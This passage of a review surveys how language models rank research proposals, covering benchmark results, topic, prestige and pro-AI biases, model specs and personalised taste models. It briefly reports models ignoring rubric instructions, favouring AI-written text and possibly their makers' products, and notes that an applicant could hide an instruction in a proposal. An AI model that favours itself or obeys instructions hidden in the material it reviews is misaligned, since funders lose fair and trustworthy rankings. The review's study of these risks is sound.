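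Requiring strong confidence and a two-point gap also removed most of the hard cases, where agreement between raters was close to chance. Some disagreement remained, because the team kept pairs even when other raters disagreed with the label. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other raters' scores contradicted it. A fund would most want help with the excluded cases, but the team had a good reason to leave them out, because a model can't be right or wrong about a pair on which experts divide evenly. A fund could use such pairs to train a system to predict when raters will split, and send those proposals to a human panel.

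### The influence of whoever writes the question

The team thought all the proposals answered their questions well enough, so the rubric instructed raters to judge the ideas themselves. The models received the same rubric but often failed to follow it. When they compared two proposals for the same question, 42% of their explanations relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals were for different questions. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 percentage points on same-question pairs. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs per model.

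Suppose a company asks the question about prompt injection and receives two proposals. One team would build a better test from attacks seen in deployment. Another would study whether AI agents that read untrusted web pages should have access to customers' passwords at all. The first proposal answers the question more directly, because the company asked why the benchmarks were misleading. A rater following the rubric could still consider the second more important for users. A model that gives too much weight to the question would tend to choose the first, so whoever wrote the question would have influenced the ranking without changing any scoring criterion.

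A funder may want this, since it issues a call for proposals to get certain problems solved. The question can also supply useful context. Fable 5's accuracy on pairs from different questions fell from 69% to 61% when the team hid the questions. A funder that wants to know how much its wording affects the ranking could rank the same proposals with the question shown, hidden, and rewritten from a user's point of view.

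### What a low score on TASTE means

Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models in the standard test, with 60%, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. The newest model in the test, Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, scored 51%.

A low score shows that a model disagreed with these raters, but it does not show that the model chose badly. Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare the proposals in each pair on importance, tractability and novelty. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own judgements of importance (0.56 to 0.83). The raters' preferences correlated only weakly with the models' judgements of importance (0.07 to 0.23) and more strongly with the models' judgements of novelty (0.36 to 0.51). The raters may have judged importance better than the models did,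 or they may have rewarded originality for its own sake. In the second case, a fund that trained a system on their labels would favour original projects more than it intended.

Some readers objected that the comparison with humans was unfair, because the raters had discussed the proposals while the models had worked alone. The developers agreed it would be more precise to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Another reader thought ten minutes per proposal was too short to form a considered opinion, and pointed out that Fable 5 had no web search and wrote only a short analysis. Another worry was that Anthropic could use the benchmark to improve research judgement in general, and so speed up the development of more capable AI as well as safety work. The developers thought this was possible but expected the safety community to benefit more.

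Models do much better when people have already chosen the problem and an experiment can show who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI development, with a separate agent to write the code. To reach the same score, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human experts. Being good at designing experiments therefore doesn't seem to make a model agree with experts about which experiments are worth funding.

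### Rating arguments instead of projects

Many disputes about safety research depend on questions that no experiment can settle, such as what would count as an AI system being honest. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can often still agree on whether an argument for or against it is good. They collected 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, ethics, politics and other subjects. Raters gave each critique an overall score, and also scored how central its target was, how strongly it attacked that target, and whether it was correct, clear and free of irrelevant material.

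The approach could help a fund whose evaluators want different things, because they might agree that an objection to a proposal is sound even if they disagree about whether it is decisive. In a published example that supports this, four raters gave a critique of approval voting overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, partly because raters can divide credit differently between strength and centrality. Detailed scores may therefore make a disagreement look larger than it is.

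One person still sets most of the standard. Emery Cooper, the first author, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings and reconsidered those that differed most from the best AI judges' scores. This may have caught mistakes, but it also gave models some influence over the human ratings. Other researchers have since adopted the dataset. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, scores models by how far their ratings of 747 critiques differ from one reference rater's. A model that had sound reasons for rejecting that rater's view of a good argument would get a worse score. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are partly subjective. They also warn that models could score well by recognising writing style, because the team's long critiques were almost always strong.

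Narrow rater pools are common in this kind of work. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed who had rated the arguments in existing datasets and found little social diversity among the raters and little information about them. It favours keeping each person's ratings separate instead of merging them. A fund that kept ratings separate could check whether a proposal ranked low because everyone disliked it or because one group did.

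### When experts share a mistake

Even a large and diverse panel can be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They count deciding which research directions deserve resources among these tasks. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A system trained on those physicists' preferences would presumably have recommended more research on the aether, and almost any panel of physicists would have approved.

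Training on human approval could make such mistakes harder to find. If raters notice some kinds of error and miss others, a system trained on their approval will tend to keep the errors they miss. Adding raters helps less when they share assumptions, because their judgements aren't independent, so agreement between ten researchers from one community is weaker evidence than it appears. Discussion in pairs can correct a misreading but not a belief that both people hold.

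Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mainly about safety assessments, where one overconfident conclusion could lead a company to release a dangerous system. A poor funding decision is usually easier to reverse, since a fund can choose differently in its next round. Reversing it becomes harder if many funders use similar rankings for years, because few researchers may still be working on the neglected idea that would have exposed the mistake.

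In its work on automated alignment researchers, Anthropic avoids part of the problem by giving them tasks where a benchmark measures whether a fix works. People still have to decide which failures deserve a benchmark. For tasks without one, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on completed research projects whose results came out after the systems' training cutoff. A fund could adapt this by having a prioritizer rank several old proposals and comparing its ranking with the projects' results. The test would reveal errors that the original reviewers shared, but only if someone had funded the projects those reviewers ranked low.

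## Preferences that language models bring to research topics

A fund could ask a general-purpose language model to rank its proposals without using past records or expert labels. The model's training has already made it score some subjects higher than others, so the ranking would still have priorities built in. Researchers call these tendencies preferences or biases, without implying that the model wants anything.

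### How a model comes to favour a topic

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) cites evidence that models tend to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. A model trained on much more writing about genomes than about nursing surveys might therefore score genome research higher, partly because its text is more predictable.

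Developers then use human feedback to train the model to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. This can affect the model's preferences between research topics even if nobody rates an answer about research. For instance, if the feedback leads a model to weigh rigour more heavily than originality, it may favour randomised trials. Developers also choose the training text and may add rules to reduce political or legal risks. Thelwall offers all of these as possible causes, but nobody has yet shown how much each one contributes to the model's preferences.

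### Viruses, patients and questionnaires

Thelwall looked for such preferences in 73,489 articles published between 2020 and 2023 in 15 large health and life science journals. Two openly available models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored the articles. Their instructions used the criteria of the UK's national research assessment, which grades rigour, originality and significance from one star (nationally relevant) to four (world leading). A model can score the same text differently each time, so each model scored every article five times and Thelwall averaged the results.

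Thelwall then split the articles at the median score and compared the words in their titles and abstracts. The table shows some of the differences for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Word | Share of higher-scoring articles | Share of lower-scoring articles |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| genes | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

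Style also seemed to matter. The word most strongly associated with high scores was "we", which appeared in 55.5% of the higher-scoring articles and 39.1% of the others. Similar topic differences appeared within individual journals. Articles that mentioned genes tended to score higher in four of them, and articles that mentioned patients tended to score lower in six. Some of the overall topic pattern could still reflect differences between journals, if the one on viruses is more selective than the one on healthcare.

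This pattern alone doesn't prove that GPT-OSS-120B is biased, because the virus studies may have been better. Thelwall defines bias as a systematic departure from the correct score, which could be the average score from a large group of experts. Nobody had collected such scores for these articles. Experts in the UK's 2021 assessment also tended to score education and qualitative research lower, so the model may have reproduced a human judgement, fair or not.

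Comparing two models can prove that there is bias even when the true difference in quality between two topics is unknown. Suppose the true difference in average quality between virus research and machine-learning research is g. One model estimates the difference as a and the other as b, so their errors are a − g and b − g. If a and b differ, the errors can't both be zero, so at least one model must be biased, though the comparison doesn't show which. If a and b are equal, the models may both be right or may share the same error.

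Thelwall did find that GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to research on viruses and genomes, and Gemma 3 to machine learning and randomised trials. GPT-OSS-120B also spread its scores more widely, which could exaggerate some gaps without changing the order of topics. But the wider spread can't explain why articles that mentioned "prevalence" tended to score low with Gemma 3 and relatively high with GPT-OSS-120B.

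GPT-OSS-120B scored machine-learning articles relatively higher from their abstracts than from their full texts, so its scores were biased for at least one of the two inputs. A fund that asks for short summaries to save money could therefore change which topics score well.

The two models' average scores for the 15 journals were strongly correlated, however, so switching from one to the other would leave most of the pattern in place. Thelwall warns that if evaluators used such scores for grants, more money might go to virus research and less to surveys. Larger models may differ less from each other than these two did, but that would not show that they are less biased.

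### AI as the default recommendation

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether models favour AI as a subject. The first version, from January, asked 17 models for ranked lists of five fields to study, industries to work in, sectors to invest in or kinds of start-up to found. None of the 100 questions mentioned AI. A later version used 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the table, proprietary models are those whose developers keep the trained parameters private, and open-weight models are those anyone can download. The later version's figures give each model equal weight.

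| | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| January: lists that included AI | 88% | 75% |
| January: average position of AI when listed | 1.22 | 1.79 |
| Later: lists that included AI | 78% | 74% |
| Later: average position of AI when listed | 1.17 | 1.27 |

In January, proprietary models recommended AI more often and ranked it higher. The gap was much smaller in the later version, but the set of models had also changed, so this doesn't show that any particular model improved. When asked what to study, the newer models included AI in almost 99% of their lists.

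AI may deserve a high place on such lists, and there is no correct answer to compare them with. The questions also asked for the best or most promising current options, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work showing that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

Their salary experiment does have a correct answer. In the later version, models estimated salaries for jobs in US visa records and overestimated pay for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than for similar jobs outside AI. The researchers then changed only the job title. An AI-related title raised the estimate by about 10%, more than the actual pay difference between the matched jobs could justify. The effect was similar in proprietary and open-weight models.

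The January version reports a test of 12 open-weight models that suggests one possible cause. The researchers compared the models' internal representations of 14 academic fields with those of short phrases. On average, "Artificial Intelligence" was the field closest to phrases like "the leading academic discipline", but also to phrases like "the most disappointing academic discipline". Models may therefore suggest AI partly because they closely associate it with the idea of an academic field, whether good or bad.

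None of these experiments involved research proposals. A preference for AI would probably not help the fund choose between its three projects, since all three concern AI. It would matter more to a national science agency choosing between machine learning and soil science.

### What reviewers reward without saying so

Models also learn from a scientific culture in which reviewers' stated reasons may differ from their actual ones. In *Language Models Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used models to look for these hidden criteria. They started with 5,000 pairs of computer science conference submissions in which human reviewers had scored one paper much higher than the other.

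The researchers first asked a model what makes one paper stronger than another, without showing it any papers. They then gave it summaries of some pairs of papers and asked why the better-scoring paper in each might have seemed stronger. A second model checked which of the 5,000 pairs each reason fitted, and the first model suggested new reasons for the pairs that were still unexplained. After four rounds, 20 reasons covered 97% of the pairs.

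Before seeing any papers, the model listed theoretical rigour in 92% of its sets of 20 reasons, but a lack of rigour fitted only 18% of the pairs. Poor engagement with neighbouring fields appeared in 6% of the original sets but fitted 77% of the pairs. Reviewers' written comments correlated moderately (0.49) with the model's original reasons but hardly at all (−0.14) with how many pairs each reason fitted. Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers reward good storytelling and links to other literature more than they admit.

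The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because a reason can fit a pair of papers without having influenced the reviewers. The second model also worked from AI-written summaries, which may show a paper's links to other fields more clearly than the quality of its proofs. Even so, the results give a fund cause to check whether a model's choices match its stated reasons. A model could give a low rank to a proposal on an isolated problem because the proposal lacks an appealing story, but emphasise rigour in its explanation.

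### Research about risks, and text written by AI

Too little discussion of social and ethical issues was one of the reasons that fitted many pairs, which suggests that human reviewers may value such discussion. AI reviewers may respond differently when a paper is mainly about something that can go wrong.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had the model DeepSeek-R1 review 100 real conference submissions and compared them with AI-written papers on the same topics. Human-written papers tended to score lower when their abstracts contained more words about problems such as bias, risk, attacks and limitations, but AI-written papers with more of these words tended to score higher, perhaps because they described the problems in more positive terms.

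After five rounds of revision, DeepSeek-R1 still rejected 5% of the human-written papers. Li and colleagues argue that it undervalued this work, but the evidence is weak because human reviewers had given these papers only about 5 out of 10 and a conference had accepted just one of them.

This possible bias matters for alignment science because much of the field studies failures. The fund's interpretability project is about deception and its hiring study is about discrimination, while the customer-service project is meant to improve a product. A model that marks down negative language might favour the customer-service project even if its instructions treated all three subjects equally. But the experiment found only a correlation in finished papers, and nobody has shown that it holds for safety proposals.

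DeepSeek-R1 also favoured the AI-written papers over the human ones, scoring them higher in 66% of comparisons and lower in 26%. The AI-written papers contained predicted results instead of results from real experiments. For the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, human judges preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written paper 33.3% of the time. When an AI system rewrote 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

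Other evidence for self-preference is weaker. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to choose between papers based on abstracts written by people or by GPT-4. It chose the GPT-4 abstracts 77% of the time. Human research assistants also chose them 60% of the time, and some expressed no preference, so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. Laurito and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

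*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), a much larger study, shows how self-preference can appear where there is none. It analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences. At one conference, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. But AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers of both kinds more generously, and weak papers were more likely to be AI-assisted. Once Sharma and colleagues accounted for paper quality, the apparent favouritism disappeared.

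The two results can both be true, because the second study looked for favouritism among people who reviewed with AI help, whereas DeepSeek-R1 reviewed alone. A fund would have more reason to worry about self-preference if it removed people from the process. Its review scores might also become less useful, since Sharma and colleagues found that fully AI-written reviews gave such similar scores that they barely separated good papers from bad ones.

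### Famous institutions

Experiments can test the effect of prestige by changing only the name attached to a piece of research. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) did this with 252 conference submissions and nine models, attributing each paper to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Every model favoured the highly ranked group. For accepted papers, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored the version with the stronger affiliation higher in 25% of comparisons, the version with the weaker affiliation higher in 7%, and the two equally in the rest.

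Whole-number scores can hide smaller preferences. For seven models, the researchers also calculated a "soft" rating by multiplying each possible score by the probability the model gave it and adding the results:

soft rating = Σ (score × probability of that score)

Suppose a model gives a paper from a little-known university a 60% chance of scoring 6 and a 40% chance of scoring 7. Its soft rating, the probability-weighted average, is 6.4. If naming a famous university instead changes the chances to 55% and 45%, the soft rating rises to 6.45, but the model still prints a 6. Ministral 8B's printed scores for accepted papers favoured the stronger affiliation in only 4.3% of comparisons, while its soft ratings did so in 68.6%. The soft-rating figure includes even tiny differences, so it measures how consistent the preference was, not how large.

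In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten published papers, varying the author's name and university. A less prestigious university lowered quality scores by only about 1% when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. The researchers expect larger effects on weaker papers, where a small change could more easily decide the outcome. No human reviewers scored the same versions, so the experiment can't show whether the model is more biased than people.

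Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities, but deleting names may not be enough. GPT-4o mini initially identified who wrote six of the ten papers, and the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this. Wen and colleagues' specially trained system still performed well when they added famous laboratories' names to losing ideas, so the problem isn't inevitable. The prestige experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

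A researcher's affiliation is more relevant to a proposal than to a finished paper, because a well-equipped laboratory may be more likely to complete a difficult project. A fund could check this against its own records, but how many successful projects it should give up to support newcomers is a value judgement.

### A developer's own interests

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model ranks research higher when the results would benefit the company that made it. Two projects have studied related behaviour, but neither covers research topics. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) audits whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favour their own makers' models when users ask which AI system to choose. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* tests models by repeatedly making them choose between two companies, people or countries. One question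 is which company's growing influence the model would welcome more.

Kanke found that agents' rankings agreed more with those of models from the same company. This doesn't show that the agents favour the company's interests, because similar training could produce similar tastes.

A fund could test whether models favour their own makers. It could write three versions of a proposal to look for faults in a commercial model, identical except that one names a product from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google. Models from all three companies would then score each version. If every model gave the Google version a low score, the most likely explanation would be something about that product or its reputation. If only Google's model did so, that would suggest favouritism, especially if the other models also gave low scores to studies of their own makers' products.

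### Preferences without a true ranking

Researchers can check salary estimates against pay records, and identical papers should receive the same score whichever university's name appears on them. There is no similar standard for ranking a virus study, a patient survey and a test for deceptive AI. Thelwall's comparison can therefore show that at least one of two models is biased, but not which one a fund should use. Averaging their scores would not remove a bias that both share.

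Expert opinion is only a partial substitute, since experts can share a mistake or, like TASTE's raters, disagree too often for their average to be stable.

Some of these disputes depend on facts, such as whether earlier surveys changed how hospitals treated patients. Others depend on how much a funder values patients' experience compared with knowledge of a virus, and comparing models cannot settle these. A fund could still use Thelwall's method to find the disputes that matter to it. It could have several models score its past proposals, then ask people with different priorities to examine the topics on which the models disagree most and a sample of the topics that every model ranks low.

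## Who writes the instructions and scoring criteria

A fund that dislikes a model's preferences can tell it what to value. Instructions are the easiest part of a prioritizer to change, since a programme officer can rewrite a rubric in an afternoon. But the company that made the model has already trained it to follow the company's rules, and the employee who runs the ranking adds a request on top of the fund's rubric. These instructions can conflict or leave gaps that the model has to fill.

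### From the model's maker to the programme officer

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that these levels determine which one the model should follow when two conflict. OpenAI calls this the chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), in the October 2026 version OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. Developers are organisations that build applications on the model, so a fund that sets up its own ranking tool is a developer and its programme officer is a user.

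Suppose the fund's rubric requires the model to consider both present harms and catastrophic risk, and a programme officer asks for a ranking that ignores present harms. The model should follow the rubric because the fund's instruction has more authority. If the fund had written nothing on the subject, the model should follow the officer's request.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new Spec with the previous version and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. Only the Spec can set rules at the highest level. Users can explicitly override some lower-level principles, and context alone can override weaker defaults.

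OpenAI's rules would seldom overrule a fund directly. Under the 2025 version, models should obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). None of the fund's three projects seems likely to fall into one of these categories.

OpenAI has more influence on questions that the fund's instructions don't settle. A rubric that lists "importance" as a criterion, for example, doesn't determine whether a hiring study matters more than an interpretability study. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. This helps a fund with a short rubric, but it makes the ranking depend more on how OpenAI trained the model to infer what a fund wants.

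The Spec limits how far a model should take such inferences. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out consequences a person has overlooked, but should leave the decision to that person. The same applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. If a fund's criteria seemed to neglect job applicants, the model should mention this and then apply the criteria as written.

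Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Mowshowitz says the constitution emphasizes character and virtue while OpenAI emphasizes principles and rules of action, and thinks the two companies have moved further apart. Claude and an OpenAI model might therefore fill the gaps in a vague rubric differently. A fund could check by giving both models a short rubric and then a detailed one. If the models' rankings were more similar under the detailed rubric, the gaps in the short one probably caused some of the difference.

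These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and models don't always comply. In the TASTE experiments, for example, models often failed to follow the rubric's instruction to judge the ideas themselves. Applicants have no authority over the ranking, but the model reads their proposals, and a dishonest applicant could hide an instruction in one. Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec lists manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk.

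### A tournament between hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, lets a user set the goal in ordinary language. According to Khosrowi, the user specifies a research problem and any constraints. A group of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model then generates ideas, reviews them and has them compete, and the system presents the most promising ones. The user can respond with feedback, questions or suggestions.

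A common way to score this kind of competition is the Elo system, which chess players use. Each hypothesis has a rating, and if A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how fast ratings move. If both hypotheses start at 1200 and K is 32, the winner rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184. The formula is a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry model.

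A tournament can turn a slight preference into a clear ranking. Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally good, but a phrase in the judging instructions makes the judge choose A in 60% of their matches. Over 25 independent matches, A would win the majority about 85% of the time. More matches make the ranking more stable, but they can't remove a preference that comes from the instructions. Whoever writes the criteria for a single match may therefore influence the ranking more than the wording suggests.

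In one test, a team at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist about a mechanism by which genes move between bacteria. The team had already confirmed the answer by experiment but had not published it. The co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's answer, and some of the other hypotheses in the top five gave the team new lines of research. This is a single case, but it suggests that the co-scientist can rank answers well when scientists supply a precise question. It doesn't show whether the system could judge which questions are worth answering, because the scientists had already chosen the question.

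### How much the wording can change a score

In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) tested whether a change of wording could make an AI evaluator favor one side. ChatGPT scored 1,490 sociology articles from their titles and abstracts. The articles came from eight pairs of competing paradigms, which are shared assumptions and methods that define good research for their followers. One pair set sociologists who model society with large datasets against critics who argue that data are never neutral.

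The main instructions were always the UK's official guidance for assessing research. The researchers changed only the short request after the guidance. They kept it neutral, told ChatGPT that it followed one of the two paradigms, or added that it also opposed the other.

ChatGPT scored articles highest when told to follow the article's own paradigm, and lowest when told to follow the rival paradigm and oppose the article's. Supportive instructions raised scores only slightly above those from a neutral ChatGPT, while hostile instructions sometimes lowered them a lot. If the same pattern held for AI research, telling a model that it works for a fund focused on catastrophic risk might raise the interpretability project's score only slightly but lower the hiring study's a lot.

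The experiment used one model and one academic field, and the researchers designed it to make an effect easy to find. ChatGPT itself suggested the eight pairs of paradigms and wrote the database searches that found the articles. A second study used five pairs that were more tightly defined. The results show that wording can produce partisan scores, but not how often ordinary rubrics do so by accident.

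A single word could have an accidental effect. Thelwall and colleagues point out that "rigour" can mean reproducible results with as little subjectivity as possible, or careful interpretation and attention to context. The fund's customer-service project would probably do well under the first meaning, because the engineers can count wrong answers. A hiring study based on interviews with rejected applicants would do better under the second. The fund might believe it had asked for quality in general when the model had applied one field's idea of quality.

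Favouring one approach can be appropriate when a fund exists to support that kind of research, because the instruction then reflects the fund's policy and applicants can decide whether to apply. It is a problem when nobody chose the policy. A fund can rewrite a partisan sentence more easily than it can remove the topic preferences that Thelwall found in models with standard instructions.

### Systems fitted to one researcher

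People often find it easier to say which of two ideas they prefer than to write down why, and a system can infer a researcher's criteria from such judgements. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two PhD researchers and three language models rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. The team then trained one model per rater to predict that rater's preferences. The table shows how often the five trained models picked the idea that a PhD researcher had rated higher, on requests left out of training.

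| Preferences to predict | Trained on the same person's ratings | Trained on the other person's ratings | Trained on a language model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| Second researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Most of what the system learned about one researcher also applied to the other. The language models' ratings were a much worse guide to either researcher, though the comparison isn't exact because the models trained on those ratings also read a literature review. For these two researchers, a colleague's ratings would have been a better substitute than a general-purpose model's.

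Gu and colleagues then used each prediction model to train a smaller model to write ideas. They rewarded it with the formula

reward = predicted taste − penalties

The penalties cover faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance, coherence, format and length. Suppose one idea has a predicted taste score of 4.6 but loses 0.5 for low significance, while another scores 4.3 and loses nothing. The second gets the higher reward, 4.3 against 4.1, even though the researcher would probably prefer the first. The developers' view of good research therefore still affects which ideas are rewarded in a system built around the researcher's taste.

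The team measured how much each part contributed using one rater, GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra chose the full system's ideas over those from a version without the five quality penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, and over those from a version without the taste score in 51 of 76. The general quality penalties therefore seem to have mattered more than the personal taste score, at least for this model. The first PhD researcher preferred the personalised system's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older general model, in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30, but either result could easily be due to chance.

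Fan and colleagues tried to learn a researcher's taste from only 15 comparisons. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It then compares two proposals with a weighted sum,

preference for A over B = Σ weight × (A's score − B's score) + adjustments

where the adjustments come from rules that apply only to certain kinds of proposal. If A scores 1 point higher on novelty and B scores 2 points higher on generality, weights of 0.5 and 0.3 give −0.1, so B wins. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.7 would choose A. The system starts with weights and rules meant to represent researchers in general and adjusts them to fit one person's choices.

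The starting point comes from privileged hindsight distillation. During training, a "teacher" model receives information about what happened after a proposal, such as its results and citations, and uses it to improve the written scoring rules. If hindsight shows that a proposal earned a high novelty score from unsupported claims, the teacher can revise the rules to require better evidence. The finished system uses only the information available at the time of the proposal. Language models also supplied the reference judgements for this training, so hindsight doesn't make the starting point independent of AI preferences.

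Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each tested the system on ten new comparisons. The system got credit only if it chose correctly with the proposals in both orders, and comparisons counted for more when the researcher felt confident. The personalised system scored 0.693 out of 1, while the starting model scored 0.680 without personal feedback. With only 70 comparisons, this difference is too small to show a reliable benefit. Changing the starting model had a much larger effect. With the same feedback, the score fell to 0.644 when Fan and colleagues started from Scientific Judge, the citation-trained model, and to 0.583 when they started from a general-purpose judge. The supplier of the starting model can therefore influence the ranking even after the system has adapted to its user.

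However, two of the researchers made opposite choices between the same proposals, so no single ranking could satisfy both. A tool that learned each researcher's tastes could help both find suitable work, and science might benefit if they then pursued different problems.

In a separate trial, 20 researchers from four fields explored proposals chosen by the personalised system and by a model given each researcher's history in its prompt. When the two systems' choices were compared directly and one attracted more engagement, meaning that the researcher inspected, refined or adopted it, that choice came from the personalised system 68% of the time. This is useful evidence that the system finds proposals people want to work on. But a researcher may adopt a proposal because it resembles earlier work, and neither study carried out the ideas to see whether they led to better research.

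Both systems treat a habit and a considered judgement as the same kind of evidence. If a researcher rejects a proposal without knowing about a relevant result, the system may learn to rank similar proposals low. OpenAI's Spec sets a higher standard, under which models should consider how users might respond to relevant information. A personalised tool could come closer to that standard by occasionally showing the researcher a low-ranked proposal with the best argument for it, then recording whether their choice changed.

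Whether it is harmful for the tool to confirm its user's habits also depends on who bears the consequences. Scientists choosing their own next project may reasonably follow their taste, but a programme officer who fitted the same tool to past personal choices would be spending the fund's $500,000 according to preferences the fund had never adopted.

### People set the values and the machine ranks

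Rubrics, stated goals and taste models all involve a similar division of labour, in which people decide what matters and the machine finds the projects that best serve it. This division is attractive because it leaves value judgements to people and forecasting to the machine, which may be better at it. Khosrowi's four objections to this division apply with different force to the newer systems.

Khosrowi complains that users can't tell a system what they value, but he names the AI co-scientist as a possible exception because a detailed request may settle the values that define an inquiry's scope. He is less sure about what happens afterwards, because the system's agents go through many internal rounds.

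Fan and colleagues' weights make some hidden values visible, because a researcher could read them and notice that novelty counts twice as much as depth. But the scores that the weights multiply still come from a language model, so a researcher might approve of the weight on importance without knowing what the model scores as important.

Khosrowi allows that machines could help people work out values that emerge only as research proceeds, and a system that learns from each new choice can follow some changes in those values. But in one test of Fan and colleagues' method with a smaller language model, more feedback didn't always help. The score rose from 0.538 with no feedback to 0.648 after 13 comparisons, then fell to 0.613 after 15. The method can only change how it uses its six criteria. If a researcher came to care about who bears a technology's risks, somebody would have to add a criterion,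 because no existing weight would correspond directly to that concern.

Even when a prioritizer is better configured, people in a hurry can accept its recommendations without much thought. Staff might be less willing to question a ranking if they are told it follows their fund's own values. Khosrowi sees no clear way to design institutions that make people reflect, but an organisation can at least require a person to review certain decisions.

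### A foundation that screens proposals with AI

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which funds biomedical research, has introduced AI screening of proposals to reduce the administrative work of evaluating them. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (2024) describes the foundation's pilot, in which an algorithm flagged proposals it classified as immature so that a human overseer could consider removing them before peer review.

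Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in a later version, three algorithms trained on successful past applications flagged 122 of 714 proposals as unlikely to be selected. Two human reviewers restored 46 of these, and the foundation rejected the other 76. It sent the remaining 638 to specialist reviewers and funded 34, the same number that CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* gives for 2025.

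Like any system trained on a funder's past awards, the algorithms may flag a proposal because it is unlike earlier winners. The foundation's stated aim of removing immature proposals doesn't justify flagging one for that reason.

The human check mattered, since the reviewers overruled the algorithms on 46 of the flagged proposals (38%). That is some evidence against Khosrowi's worry that people will accept whatever a machine recommends. The reviewers may have restored borderline cases to be careful, so the reversals don't show that the algorithms were wrong. The number of restored proposals that later won funding would be more informative. If several did, the algorithms had nearly excluded projects that the foundation's own specialists wanted.

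Applicants probably lost little in this round. About 5% of the proposals that reached specialist review won funding. If the 76 rejected proposals had been just as strong, about four of them would have been funded, and the true number was probably lower if the algorithms were better than chance at identifying weak proposals. The foundation's 2026 procedure assigns three or four reviewers to each proposal at the first stage of peer review, so rejecting 76 proposals early saves 228 to 304 reviews and gives reviewers more time for other applications. Researchers with unusual proposals probably bear more of the risk than the average applicant.

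The "la Caixa" Foundation received 800 proposals in 2026, evaluated 721 and funded 32, according to CaixaResearch. The 79 it did not evaluate may include incomplete or off-topic applications as well as any the algorithms flagged. The foundation's 2026 guidelines do not allow applicants to appeal if the eligibility process dismisses their proposal. If the foundation treats AI screening as part of that process, applicants whose proposals the algorithms wrongly flag have to rely on the human reviewers to notice the mistake.

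## How present harms are weighed against catastrophic risks

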